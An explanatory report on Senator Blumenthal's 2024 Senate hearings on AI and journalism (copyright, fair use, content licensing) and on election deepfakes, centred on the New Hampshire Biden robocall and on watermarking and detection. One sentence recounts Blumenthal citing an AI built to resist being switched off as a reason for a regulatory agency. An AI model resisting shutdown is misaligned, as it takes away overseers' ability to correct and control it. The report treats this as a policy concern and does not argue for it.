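# Richard Blumenthal's 2024 Senate hearings on AI, journalism and election deepfakes

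## What were the two hearings, and what proposal did Blumenthal bring to them?

In 2024 Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, chaired two US Senate hearings on artificial intelligence (AI). The first, on January 10, was about journalism. The second, on April 16, was about election deepfakes, which are audio, images or video made or altered with AI so that a person appears to say or do something they did not. These were the fourth and fifth of six "Oversight of AI" hearings held by the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law ("the subcommittee"), which had eleven members. Blumenthal was chair because Democrats had the Senate majority. The senior Republican, or ranking member, was Josh Hawley of Missouri.

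Blumenthal came to both hearings with a proposal that he and Hawley had published in September 2023. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework was a short outline for an AI law, and its central idea was a new federal body that would license some AI models.

### What a subcommittee hearing can do

Senators hold hearings to collect evidence in public. They invite witnesses, who submit written statements, take an oath, speak for a few minutes each and answer questions. Senators can send further questions afterwards, and the committee prints the record. A hearing cannot change the law, decide a lawsuit or order a company to change its product. To become law, a bill normally needs a committee session called a markup, where members amend and vote on it, then votes in the full Senate and the House, then the president's signature.

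In a September 2023 session, published as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.: Legislating on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Blumenthal called the hearings a means to legislation and said that the way to build a coalition was to give colleagues the information they needed. By April 2024, the limits of this approach were showing. According to the transcript of the deepfakes hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI: Election Deepfakes* (2025), Hawley complained that senators could "talk and talk" but that it was time to vote. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, was then scheduling a markup of her own bill against deceptive political deepfakes in the Rules Committee, which she chaired, rather than in Blumenthal's subcommittee.

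### The two senators

Blumenthal and Hawley are both former state attorneys general, and their AI proposals rely heavily on lawsuits and state enforcement. Both said Congress had left social media companies alone until the harm was done and was about to repeat the mistake with AI. Their worries differed somewhat. Hawley said in July 2023 that his "true nightmare" was AI in the hands of two or three corporations that had become governments unto themselves. Blumenthal spoke more often of mass unemployment and, that summer, of AI systems beyond human control.

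Blumenthal and Hawley introduced their first joint AI bill, the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, in mid-2023. MacKenzie, in *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, describes another bill the pair introduced after the hearings, which would require developers of advanced AI to submit their systems for federal testing before deployment.

### From a cloned voice to a framework

The series opened on May 16, 2023 with a cloned version of Blumenthal's voice reading a statement about technology outpacing regulation. Voice-cloning software trained on his Senate floor speeches had produced the audio, and OpenAI's ChatGPT had written the words when asked how he would open the hearing. Blumenthal then asked what would have happened if the clone had endorsed Ukraine's surrender or Vladimir Putin's leadership, according to the transcript published as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight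 of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The subcommittee heard this harmless political deepfake eleven months before it held a hearing on political deepfakes.

The witnesses that day were Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University. Licensing came up at once. Digiday's *At the Senate's first AI hearing* reported that Altman suggested an independent agency that could audit AI companies and issue licenses, while Marcus wanted a safety review like the one the Food and Drug Administration runs for medicines. Montgomery offered the main alternative, "precision regulation", which would set rules for particular uses of AI but not for the technology itself. On the news business, Klobuchar said that leaving little newspapers to sue all the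 time could not be the answer. At another point, Altman said that content creators and owners "need to benefit from this technology", but that OpenAI was still talking with people about what the economic model would be.

On July 25 Blumenthal announced that he had "come to the conclusion that we need some kind of regulatory agency". His reasons, given in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation* (2024), included pandemic-grade viruses and an AI built to resist being switched off, and he wanted the agency to invest in countermeasures as well as write rules. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, testified about AI and the misuse of biology, alongside the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Journalism and elections were not Blumenthal's main reasons for wanting an agency, but he listed legal limits on some election-related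 uses among the standards he thought both parties could accept. According to a press release from his office, *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*, he also asked about "immediate threats" to the election system.

The third hearing, on September 12, presented the framework itself. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, endorsed licenses for advanced models and for high-risk uses. William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker NVIDIA, was less supportive. He accepted that some high-risk sectors might need stricter licensing, but dismissed uncontrollable general AI as science fiction and argued that no country controlled a chokepoint in AI development. The third witness was Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University. Blumenthal told colleagues who thought existing law was enough that cars and medical devices still need their own safety rules, even though the country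 has general laws against unfair competition.

Leach (2026), who reviews the whole series of hearings in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, argues that industry witnesses supplied much of the senators' picture of AI, including the belief that nobody can stop it, and that Blumenthal was unwilling to consider regulation that would slow development or limit the companies' power. The first claim has some merit, since Altman and Smith had both recommended licensing, which became the first item in the framework. The second goes too far, because a law that requires developers to test a model before release and lets an outside body audit them could both slow development and limit the companies' power.

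### What the framework proposed

Senator Blumenthal's office published the document, which has five headings and is a few hundred words long. AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), an entry in an archive of AI laws and proposals, dates it to September 7, 2023.

The proposal begins with an independent oversight body, with which companies would have to register if they developed "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as OpenAI's GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. To get a license, a developer would have to maintain programs for managing risk, testing before deployment, governing its data and reporting harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants and would work with other enforcers, possibly including state attorneys general with powers of their own. It would also report on AI's economic effects, including on employment, and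 its staff would follow strict conflict-of-interest rules to prevent the industry from capturing it.

The outline sets no threshold for "sophisticated" and does not list high-risk uses. A tool that only clones voices is not a general-purpose model, so its maker would not need a license unless Congress or the new body decided that voice cloning was high-risk.

The next part of the proposal covers legal accountability. The oversight body could take action against AI companies, and private individuals could sue them, when a model breached privacy, violated civil rights or caused other harm that the law recognizes. Congress would make clear that Section 230, the liability shield for online services, does not cover AI. It would also directly prohibit some harms "already emerging": nonconsensual sexually explicit deepfakes of real people, AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and election interference.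 Election deepfakes would therefore be subject to a ban and a right to sue, neither of which depends on licensing.

The third heading, on national security, calls for export controls, sanctions and other legal limits on the transfer of advanced models and hardware to China, Russia, other adversaries and countries engaged in gross human rights violations.

The framework's transparency provisions would require developers to disclose essential information about a model's training data, limitations, accuracy and safety, and to give independent researchers the data they need to evaluate it. People would have a right to know when they are dealing with an AI system. Providers would have to disclose that AI made a deepfake, either by watermarking it (embedding a signal that software can use to trace its origin) or by other technical means. The oversight body would keep a public database of models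 and serious incidents. These provisions are the closest the framework comes to the concerns of the January hearing, but it does not mention copyright or payment for news.

The last heading covers consumers and children. Companies using AI in high-risk or consequential situations would need "safety brakes", which include telling people when AI is making a decision about them and letting them ask for human review. Consumers would control how AI systems use their personal data, and generative AI involving children would face strict limits.

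The proposal was an outline, not a bill. Blumenthal said in September that he had "no pride of authorship" and hoped for legislation by the end of the year, but that did not happen.

### Two kinds of license, and two legal doctrines

The word "licensing" came up at both 2024 hearings, and it can mean two unrelated things. Model licensing, which the framework proposes, would require OpenAI to meet safety conditions to get the government's permission for a model like GPT-4. Content licensing is a private contract in which OpenAI would pay, for example, a magazine publisher for the right to use its articles. A company with a model license could still owe publishers money for content. Axios' *AI and journalism debate heads to the Hill* (2024) reported on the morning of the January hearing that the news industry wanted Congress to make AI companies "obtain a license", which meant a content license.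 The two are easy to confuse because Blumenthal supported both. The law firm memo Akin Gump's *Summary of Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law Hearing* (2024) lists "licensing for content use" right next to the AI framework among the remedies he proposed that day.

Whether an AI company would owe publishers money for training on their articles depends largely on fair use. Copyright owners normally control the copying of their work, but fair use lets others copy it without permission or payment in some circumstances, such as quoting a book in a review. The law has no fixed list of permitted uses, so a court weighs the purpose of the use, especially whether it turns the original into something new; the nature of the work; how much of it the user took; and the effect on the market for the original. AI companies argued that training a model on published articles is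 fair use. The New York Times disagreed and had sued OpenAI and Microsoft two weeks before the January hearing.

Section 230, a 1996 law, says roughly that an online service is not the publisher of what its users post. If someone uploads a defamatory video, the victim can sue the uploader but usually not the site. The law fits generative AI poorly because a chatbot composes its own sentences, which its maker can hardly call a user's words. Courts had not settled the point when the hearings took place, and the Blumenthal–Hawley bill aimed to settle it by removing the protection for AI. That change might help someone defamed by a chatbot, but it would not help a newspaper whose articles a company had copied, because Section 230 exempts intellectual property and has never blocked copyright claims.

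### Who was in the room

The witnesses below are listed on the Senate Judiciary Committee's pages for the two hearings, *Oversight of A.I.: The Future of Journalism* (2024) and *Oversight of AI: Election Deepfakes* (2024).

| Hearing | Witness | Post |
|---|---|---|
| January 10, 2024 | Roger Lynch | Chief executive, Condé Nast, publisher of *The New Yorker*, *Vogue* and *Wired* |
| | Danielle Coffey | President and chief executive, News/Media Alliance |
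| | Curtis LeGeyt | President and chief executive, National Association of Broadcasters |
| | Jeff Jarvis | Professor of journalism innovation, City University of New York |
| April 16, 2024 | Zohaib Ahmed | Chief executive and co-founder, Resemble AI (voice cloning, watermarking and detection) |
| | Ben Colman | Chief executive and co-founder, Reality Defender (deepfake detection) |
| | Rijul Gupta | Chief executive, Deep Media (deepfake detection) |
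| | David Scanlan | Secretary of state of New Hampshire |

Attendance in January is a little uncertain. Akin Gump lists eleven senators as participants, but that is the subcommittee's full membership, and the memo records statements or questions from only six: Democrats Blumenthal, Klobuchar, Mazie Hirono of Hawaii and Alex Padilla of California, and Republicans Hawley and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. The April transcript is clearer, and shows that Blumenthal, Klobuchar, Hirono, Padilla and Hawley attended, along with Sheldon Whitehouse, a Rhode Island Democrat from the full Judiciary Committee. Hawley was the only Republican. Six subcommittee members were absent: Democrats Chris Coons and Jon Ossoff, and Republicans John Cornyn, Mike Lee, John Kennedy and Blackburn. The session began an hour late because the Senate had been receiving articles of impeachment from the House. Thirteen senators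 had come to hear Altman in May 2023, but only five attended that July.

Each hearing drew most of its witnesses from a different industry. Three of the four January witnesses spoke for news businesses. Among them, Coffey said she represented over 2,200 publishers (*Statement of Danielle Coffey*, 2024), and LeGeyt spoke for thousands of local television and radio stations (*Statement of Curtis LeGeyt*, 2024). The fourth, Jarvis, said he had been a journalist for fifty years and had taught journalism for eighteen (*Testimony of Jeff Jarvis*, 2024). In April, three of the four witnesses ran companies that sold voice cloning or deepfake detection, and the fourth, Scanlan, came from outside the industry. Leach describes the witnesses across the series as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, which is true of April but wrong for January.

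No large AI developer or social media company testified at either hearing. OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, IBM and NVIDIA had all sent witnesses in 2023, when the subject was AI in general. In January, when Lynch accused AI companies of taking publishers' work without paying, no one was there to respond on their behalf. Jarvis defended a broad reading of fair use, but he was speaking for himself. In April, Colman urged Congress to make platforms detect and remove dangerous deepfakes, but no platform representative was there to say whether they could do it.

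## What did the January hearing show about AI, copyright and the news business?

In Blumenthal's account, local newspapers were closing long before ChatGPT existed, and AI companies then trained their models on the papers' work without paying for it and built products that competed for their readers. He blamed the technology industry for the earlier decline too, saying big tech's growth was "directly responsible for the decline in local news", according to Time. The Senate Judiciary Committee's page for the hearing has written statements and answers but no transcript, so the fullest account of the questioning is the memo by Akin Gump, which paraphrases the speakers.

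### The decline that came before AI

Most of the figures came from the Medill journalism school at Northwestern University. Time reported that, by Medill's count, nearly one in three American newspapers had disappeared since 2005 and the number of newspaper journalists had fallen by nearly two-thirds. Public Knowledge, a Washington group that works on copyright and internet policy, cited the same research in a letter to the subcommittee on the day of the hearing. It wrote that 2.5 papers a week had closed in 2023 and that more than 200 counties had become "news deserts". Coffey garbled the number in her written statement, writing that a third of the country's publications were "set to close before 2025", which sounds like a forecast for the coming year. The third was the total loss over two decades.

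Medill's 2025 report put the loss of newspapers since 2005 at almost 40 percent. More than 130 papers had closed in the previous year, roughly the same weekly rate as in 2023. Closures lag behind lost revenue, so the steady rate doesn't rule out harm from AI, but it doesn't suggest a sudden collapse either.

Nearly all the losses that senators heard about happened before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so they can't be evidence of harm from generative AI. They do explain why publishers had so little money to fall back on. Big tech wasn't the only cause of those losses. According to Akin Gump, Blumenthal himself mentioned hedge funds that bought papers for their real estate. Public Knowledge also cited falling trust in the press and the loss of local retail advertisers as shopping moved online.

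Coffey's case against the platforms was that news publications' revenue had fallen 56 percent since 2014, while traffic to the top 46 news sites had risen 43 percent. Traffic to the biggest sites is poor evidence about small-town weeklies, which weakens her comparison. LeGeyt testified that local television stations, by contrast, were producing a record amount of local news, with 18 minutes more each weekday than the year before.

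### How articles get into AI products

A news article can reach an AI product in two ways. In training, a developer copies an enormous amount of text and uses it to adjust the model's internal numbers. The model can then write about that text, and sometimes reproduce passages of it, without looking anything up. In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, the product searches the web when a user asks a question and composes an answer from the relevant articles it finds. Retrieval matters a great deal for news because a model that finished training last year has no information about yesterday's council meeting.

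AI companies did not deny training on published articles, but they denied owing anything for it. In *Questions for the Record*, his written answers to Hawley after the hearing, Lynch (2024) said that AI companies had told Condé Nast they believed they were entitled to its content for free. LeGeyt (2024), in *Questions for the Record*, said that AI companies had approached broadcasters about licenses, often after copying their work, but that he knew of no signed agreement. Time noted, however, that OpenAI already had deals with the Associated Press and with Axel Springer, the German media company.

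Coffey's main complaint about training was that AI companies wouldn't disclose what they had copied, which made it hard for publishers to enforce their rights. She told Blumenthal that developers often stripped out the tags that would identify an article's source. She also said that an analysis her association had commissioned found significant use of news content in training data.

Jarvis pointed out that publishers could already opt out through robots.txt, a file that websites use to ask automated crawlers to stay away from some or all of their pages. Lynch replied that this came too late for models already trained, and in his written answers he described a further problem with search. Condé Nast lets Google's search crawler through its paywalls so that readers can find its articles, but blocks the separate crawler that Google uses for AI training. Google's AI answers also draw on search,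 so text from behind the paywall can still appear in them, and the only sure way to prevent that is to leave Google Search.

Coffey compared this to tying, the antitrust term for making a customer accept one product to get another. It was probably the most practical point of the afternoon, and it did not depend on how courts would rule on AI training. The same complaint about Google appears in a submission to a later Senate hearing, published by GovInfo.

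### Were AI products taking readers?

LeGeyt gave the most concrete evidence of copying. When someone asked a well-known AI system for the latest news in Parkersburg, West Virginia, it produced stories taken almost word for word from WTAP-TV's website without permission. KFVS-TV in Cape Girardeau, Missouri, had found its stories and graphics on an AI-powered news app, often uncredited. A Southern California broadcaster reported that an AI tool was answering questions with the broadcaster's headlines and stories without linking back.

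None of these cases included a measurement of lost viewers or income. The Decoder quoted Coffey as saying that 65 percent of users already stayed on the big platforms without clicking through to the publisher. She argued that AI summaries would make this worse by leaving readers no reason to click. When Blumenthal asked about a hypothetical 30 percent fall in traffic, she said it would be devastating.

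Later evidence supports her prediction about clicks. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of about 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 percent of visits when Google showed an AI summary, and in 15 percent when it didn't. The study did not randomly assign the summaries, and people may see them more often on questions that need no further reading, but it is still much better evidence than any presented at the January hearing.

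### Should Congress decide what counts as fair use?

In written testimony reprinted in InPublishing's *Roger Lynch testifies*, Lynch asked Congress for a short law clarifying that commercial generative AI needs a license to use publishers' content in both training and output, and that neither use is fair use. He argued that fair use exists for purposes such as criticism, parody and scholarship, while AI companies were copying articles to build businesses that competed with the publishers. He also rejected the comparison with a person who learns by reading, because chatbots sometimes display text plainly derived from the works they were trained on.

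He overstated two of his claims. He said that AI tools keep "complete copies" of the works they train on. Developers make copies to assemble their training data, and models can memorize passages, but a model is not a searchable archive of everything it was trained on. He also said the law was clear that a use is not fair if it harms the market for the original. Market harm counts against fair use but does not decide the question by itself.

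Lynch believed that AI companies were already breaking the law, but he thought Congress still needed to act because lawsuits would take too long. If the cases went all the way to the Supreme Court, he said, "many, many media companies" would go out of business first.

LeGeyt disagreed about the remedy. Time quoted him calling talk of legislation "premature", and he argued that if current law clearly applied to generative AI, the market could settle the rest. He still saw a role for Congress if companies continued to refuse to license. Coffey took a position between the two. She thought existing law already made the copying illegal, but wanted Congress to require disclosure and to stop platforms from penalizing publishers that refused. In *The future of journalism*, an article for the publishers' trade body Digital Content Next, Santoni Vicens (2024) found it somewhat surprising that witnesses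 were the ones slowing the senators down.

Jarvis was the only witness who defended the AI companies' side of the copyright question. He said that journalists constantly read each other's work and reuse the facts in it, and that the issue was whether AI should have the same right to read and learn. He used history to challenge the publishers' claim to longstanding protection. The first US copyright law, in 1790, covered maps, charts and books but not newspapers, and a 1792 law let editors mail each other their papers for free so that they could reprint articles. In 1933, publishers pressed radio stations into an agreement that limited them to two news bulletins a day.

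He had two worries about licensing. If reliable news moved behind paywalls, people and machines would be left with propaganda and spam on the free web. And if every use needed a license, large companies could pay but small competitors and open-source projects could not, so rules that publishers had sought against big tech might protect it instead. His historical argument is less persuasive than this second point, because an editor who copied another paper's stories in 1792 was supplying readers in another town, whereas an AI product can answer the original publisher's readers at the same moment.

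Public Knowledge, too, urged Congress not to write a copyright law for news. It expected courts to find that training was fair use, thought current law could deal with infringing outputs, and warned that any change to fair use would affect everyone who creates or criticizes anything. Separating training from output makes sense because a court can address near-verbatim copying, as in LeGeyt's Parkersburg example, without deciding whether training is lawful. But a small station could have an excellent claim and still be unable to afford the lawsuit.

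### Collective licensing, disclosure and joint bargaining

Hawley asked how a licensing system could work, and Lynch cited the music industry as an example. Songwriters join organizations such as ASCAP and BMI, which sell radio stations and other businesses a blanket license to a whole catalog and divide the fees among members. This spares stations from negotiating with thousands of songwriters and lets little-known songwriters collect fees without hiring a lawyer for each station. Coffey supported voluntary collective licensing for some markets, and LeGeyt said broadcasters' long experience negotiating with cable and satellite companies showed that licensing was not too complicated.

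The analogy is incomplete because radio stations pay knowing that playing a song without permission is usually illegal. If training is fair use, an AI company has much less reason to buy a blanket license, even a convenient one. Collective selling also raises antitrust problems, and ASCAP and BMI have operated under federal consent decrees since 1941. Jarvis had separately told the Copyright Office that he was concerned about compulsory licensing for training data, under which the law would require owners to license their work. Public Knowledge expected that without some collective system, the largest publishers would get deals and the rest would be left behind. It cited a report that OpenAI was offering some publishers as little as $1 million a year.

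Blumenthal suggested a searchable database of the material AI companies had used, and Coffey agreed that it would help. This was the least controversial remedy. Public Knowledge also favored disclosure about training data, as part of its support in principle for the Blumenthal–Hawley framework. A publisher could use a database to find out that a company had copied its articles, but not whether the copying was lawful or what it was worth. Coffey also wanted companies to disclose how much weight they gave each source, which is harder because a list of documents does not show how much each one contributed to a finished model.

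Blumenthal presented the framework as part of the answer. Roll Call's *AI chatbots should pay for news, bipartisan Senate group says* (2024) reports that the framework would create license requirements to guarantee that news organizations "are given credit financially and publicly" for content that AI companies use. The published outline contains no such guarantee and does not mention payment for news.

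Klobuchar and John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, had already sponsored a bill to allow joint bargaining, the Journalism Competition and Preservation Act. *Senators try again with legislation to support local journalism* (Hetzel, 2023) explains that the bill would waive antitrust law so that local news organizations could bargain jointly with companies such as Google and Facebook. According to the trade group America's Newspapers, the 2022 version would have let publishers demand arbitration if talks stalled. Coffey and LeGeyt backed the bill, and Lynch cited a study estimating that Google Search and Facebook would owe publishers between $11.9 billion and $13.9 billion a year under it. Public Knowledge called such estimates exaggerated.

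Seven months earlier, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had objected to the bill in a letter to the House speaker, *Appreciation for Your Remarks Opposing the Journalism Competition and Preservation Act* (2023). The ACLU argued that the bill would force platforms to carry a news organization's content once that organization joined a bargaining group, even if the content broke the platform's rules. It said this would violate the First Amendment, which protects a platform's choice of what to publish. It also predicted that platforms that had to pay for links would drop news or make users pay to see it. A coalition letter published by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2023) also objected to a government mandate to carry and pay for content.

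Witnesses on both sides cited foreign examples. Lynch said that Australia's law had brought publishers about $140 million a year and led them to hire journalists. Jarvis countered with Canada, where Google agreed to pay about $75 million but Meta removed news links. He said Facebook lost no traffic, while publishers lost up to a third of theirs. Within two months of the hearing, Meta announced that it would not renew its Australian deals, which strengthened Jarvis's point that a platform can refuse to pay.

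The JCPA was also a poor fit for AI. It covered only the largest platforms, so in 2024 it would have applied to Google and Meta but probably not OpenAI. It also did not say whether training was fair use. The Judiciary Committee approved the bill in 2023, but the full Senate never voted on it, and it lapsed in January 2025. Public Knowledge preferred direct support for local news, such as tax credits for hiring journalists and for small businesses that advertise locally. Since most of the decline came before AI, that approach addresses more of the problem than a copyright rule would.

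### Courts, deals and a new bill

The first major rulings gave neither Lynch nor the AI companies all they wanted. In February 2025, in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, a federal judge rejected a fair use defense from a company that had copied legal summaries to build a competing research tool, although the tool was not generative AI. In June 2025, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training a language model on lawfully bought books was fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. The authors' remaining claim was about piracy, so the settlement did not set a price for training.

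Two days after the Anthropic ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta* for Meta because the authors had presented too little evidence of market harm. He added that training without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances, since AI could flood the market with competing work. Public Knowledge's prediction about training held up fairly well in these two cases, but under Chhabria's reasoning, publishers could make a stronger case with evidence of lost readers, which the January hearing lacked.

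The New York Times's lawsuit supports Lynch's complaint about delay. The paper sued in December 2023, and Judge Sidney Stein did not allow its main copyright claims to go forward until spring 2025. The Times reported spending $10.8 million on AI litigation in 2024, far more than a local paper could afford.

In May 2025 the US Copyright Office released a prepublication version of its report on AI training. The Office concluded that some training would be fair use and some would not, and that the case for fair use was weakest for commercial copying on a vast scale to produce competing work, especially from illegally obtained sources. It was also skeptical of retrieval products that summarize news articles instead of linking to them. These conclusions were encouraging for Lynch and Coffey, but the Office sided with LeGeyt on the remedy and recommended letting the licensing market develop without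 government intervention for the time being.

Condé Nast joined that market in August 2024, seven months after Lynch told senators that AI companies expected his content for free. It signed a multiyear agreement with OpenAI that let ChatGPT display material from its magazines. Congress had not clarified the law in the meantime, so Lynch was too pessimistic about his own company's prospects. He may still have been right about smaller publishers, which have less to sell and pose less of a threat in court. The deal did not end Condé Nast's disputes with the industry, and in February 2025 it joined other publishers in suing the AI company Cohere.

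In July 2025, Blumenthal and Hawley introduced the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act, which would let people sue companies that train AI on their personal data or copyrighted work without their express prior consent. Lynch had asked Congress to clarify fair use, but the bill would instead create a separate right to sue that reaches well beyond the news business. It is open to the objection Jarvis raised at the January 2024 hearing that the largest companies are best able to obtain millions of permissions.

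## What did the April hearing show about deepfakes and elections?

The April hearing began with a fake phone call from President Joe Biden, an incident that investigators had already largely traced. Blumenthal played a recording of the call and warned that "a deluge of deception, disinformation, and deepfakes" was about to descend on the public, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee transcript.

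### The New Hampshire robocall

On the evening of January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of likely Democratic voters got a call in what sounded like Biden's voice. The speaker dismissed Republican efforts to draw Democrats into their primary as "a bunch of malarkey", a favorite Biden word, and told voters, "It's important that you save your vote for the November election." In fact, voting in a primary doesn't stop anyone from voting in November.

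Steve Kramer, a longtime political consultant, was behind the call. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone companies, later fined him, and its *Forfeiture Order* (2024) gives the fullest account of what he did. Kramer approached a calling company on Friday. On Saturday morning he emailed a script to an acquaintance, a New Orleans street magician, who cloned Biden's voice with ElevenLabs software and sent back two versions a little over an hour later. Kramer's father paid the magician $150. On Sunday Kramer told the calling company to display someone else's phone number, a practice called spoofing. The number belonged to a former chair of the state Democratic Party who was leading an effort to get voters to write in Biden's name. Kramer told investigators that people were more likely to answer a New Hampshire number, and that he chose hers because of her contacts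 in the media.

David Scanlan, New Hampshire's secretary of state, testified that investigators put the number of calls between 5,000 and 25,000. Kramer had asked the calling company for about 25,000 and later told investigators he had called 5,000 people. Company records obtained by the FCC show 9,581 calls.

Reporters began phoning Scanlan that same Sunday, and state officials soon told voters to ignore the message. Scanlan said turnout broke the record for a Republican primary, and for a Democratic primary with an incumbent president seeking a second term. He concluded that the call "did not seem to have an impact", though he agreed with Blumenthal that nobody could be certain. Turnout figures cannot settle the question, because even if one in ten of the calls had kept a voter at home, the Democratic primary would have lost fewer than 1,000 of its about 120,000 voters.

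Scanlan was more worried that someone with little experience of AI had made the call so easily. He thought the call was "kind of primitive" and pointed out that a human impressionist could have recorded the same message, but he expected convincing video to be worse.

On May 23, 2024, the FCC proposed fining Kramer $6 million. The same day, the New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Steven Kramer Charged with Voter Suppression Over AI-Generated President Biden Robocalls* (2024) announced his indictment for felony voter suppression and misdemeanor impersonation of a candidate. He never formally answered the FCC, which imposed the full fine in September. Lingo Telecom, the carrier that put the calls onto the phone network, faced a $2 million fine for sending them without proper caller ID verification, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Two FCC Actions on AI* (2024). It settled for $1 million.

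Jurors acquitted Kramer in June 2025 of all 22 state charges, 11 for voter suppression and 11 for impersonating a candidate (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*). He admitted arranging the calls but said he had meant them as a warning about AI, his "one good deed this year". His lawyers argued that the suppression law didn't apply because the primary, which the national Democratic Party had not sanctioned, was a meaningless straw poll. They also argued that he had not impersonated a candidate, since the message did not include Biden's name and Biden had not put himself on the ballot. Kramer told the Associated Press that he would not pay the federal fine.

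At the hearing, Sheldon Whitehouse asked where the gaps in criminal law were, and Scanlan replied that it would probably take the New Hampshire prosecution to find out. Jurors did not have to explain their verdict, but the defense pointed to gaps in the law about what counts as an election and who counts as a candidate. Those gaps would have helped a defendant who hired an impressionist as much as one who used AI.

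### Were there really "no Federal remedies"?

Blumenthal told Scanlan that the state was investigating under its own law, "but there're no Federal remedies". Taken literally, that was wrong. The FCC had already ruled on February 8 that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, a 1991 law that restricts robocalls. The law lets people who receive illegal robocalls sue for at least $500 a call. The League of Women Voters had also sued Kramer in federal court in March, relying partly on the Voting Rights Act.

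However, the FCC did not base the fines on its February ruling. Inside Global Tech's *FCC Fines Political Consultant $6 Million for AI-Based Deepfake Robocalls* (2024) notes that the FCC did not accuse Kramer or Lingo of breaking the robocall law. It fined Kramer under the Truth in Caller ID Act, which bans misleading caller ID information sent with intent to defraud or cause harm. Kramer would have been just as liable under that law if he had used a human impressionist, and he might have avoided liability under it by using his own number.

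Blumenthal made a better point when he asked whether Congress should create federal criminal penalties "specifically aimed at this kind of deception", since no federal crime was written specifically for AI impersonation of a candidate. Scanlan favored a federal role in national cases but wanted local ones left to the states.

### Watermarks, databases and detectors

The three company witnesses agreed that people could no longer rely on listening to tell real voices from fake ones. Zohaib Ahmed of Resemble AI played four voices, only one of which was real. Ben Colman of Reality Defender played three fake clips in which Blumenthal seemed to declare himself a diehard fan of the Red Sox, then the Royals, then the Yankees (Iyer, 2024, *Transcript*).

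When Blumenthal asked the witnesses about his framework, they disagreed about what to do. Ahmed wanted voice-cloning companies to build an inaudible watermark into everything their software produces. Platforms could then check uploads for the watermark and label them immediately, without waiting for users to report them. Ahmed said that if a developer trained a new model on recordings with his company's watermark, the watermark could show up in the new model's output. He also proposed a public database where campaigns and others would register AI-generated election content, and wanted candidates to watermark their genuine audio.

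Colman objected that watermarking "presupposes" everyone will follow the same rules. Someone planning a fraud can use open-source software that adds no watermark, and a forged watermark would give listeners false confidence. His company's software looks for traces of AI generation in the recording and reports a probability, which a platform can weigh with other evidence before it flags or blocks anything.

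Rijul Gupta of Deep Media said watermarking alone "really doesn't solve that much of a problem", and wanted several defenses at once. Besides watermarks and detection, he listed metadata about a file's origin, a database of digital fingerprints for recognizing known fakes, and "poisoning", which subtly alters a photo so that an AI tool produces garbage from it. He compared the combination to slices of Swiss cheese, where one layer may stop what slips through the holes in another.

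Each man recommended something close to what his company sold. Colman said openly, "We need regulations to require the platforms themselves to use us."

Ahmed said his detector had "98 percent accuracy", and Gupta called his error rates "very, very low". In oral testimony, neither described the recordings his claim was based on. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra et al., 2025) tested detectors on real and fake media that had circulated online in 2024. The best commercial systems were right about 89 percent of the time on audio, 82 percent on images and 78 percent on video. Leading open-source detectors did far worse than they had on older test collections. A detector can score well on fakes like those it was trained on and still miss fakes from a newer generator.

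Even a detector that is 98 percent accurate would give many false warnings on a large platform. Suppose users upload 100,000 clips, 100 of them fake, and the detector is right 98 percent of the time on both real and fake ones. It will catch 98 fakes and wrongly flag 1,998 genuine clips, so fewer than one in twenty of its warnings will be correct. This is a good reason to treat the result as one signal among several, as Colman suggested, and not to remove clips automatically because of it.

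In 2025, Wen and colleagues tried 22 kinds of attack on nine audio watermarking schemes, and none of the schemes withstood them all. Colman and Gupta were right that watermarking could not be the whole answer, though it can still help detect fakes made by careless users of mainstream tools. The magician in New Orleans may well have been one of those users. In Kramer's case, investigators traced the calls through phone companies' records. The security company Pindrop had separately identified ElevenLabs's software from the sound of the recording.

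Gupta worried most that politicians would dismiss genuine recordings as deepfakes. In August 2024 Donald Trump did something similar, falsely claiming that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to invent a crowd at a Detroit airport. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested the tactic in survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. A politician who called a scandal fake regained some support when people had read about the scandal, but generally not when they had seen it on video.

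### Did the deluge arrive?

The threat from election deepfakes did not materialize in 2024, at least in the form Blumenthal described. The News Literacy Project, a nonprofit that teaches people to evaluate news, collected about 1,000 examples of misinformation about that year's US election and found that roughly 6 percent involved generative AI. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated around major elections in several countries. Meta has an interest in reporting a low number, but the nonprofit's count was also low.

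Kapoor and Narayanan, two Princeton computer scientists, examined 78 uses of AI in elections around the world that *Wired* magazine had recorded. Half involved no intent to deceive, such as a campaign translating a candidate's speech. For the deceptive half, they judged that someone could have produced similar content cheaply without AI. Amy Klobuchar had told the subcommittee about a fake that she noted was not AI. Someone doctored a real photo of a 2022 rally to put "Defund the Police" signs in people's hands, circled her in the background, and circulated it after two police officers had been killed in Minnesota. It took about a day to get it under control.

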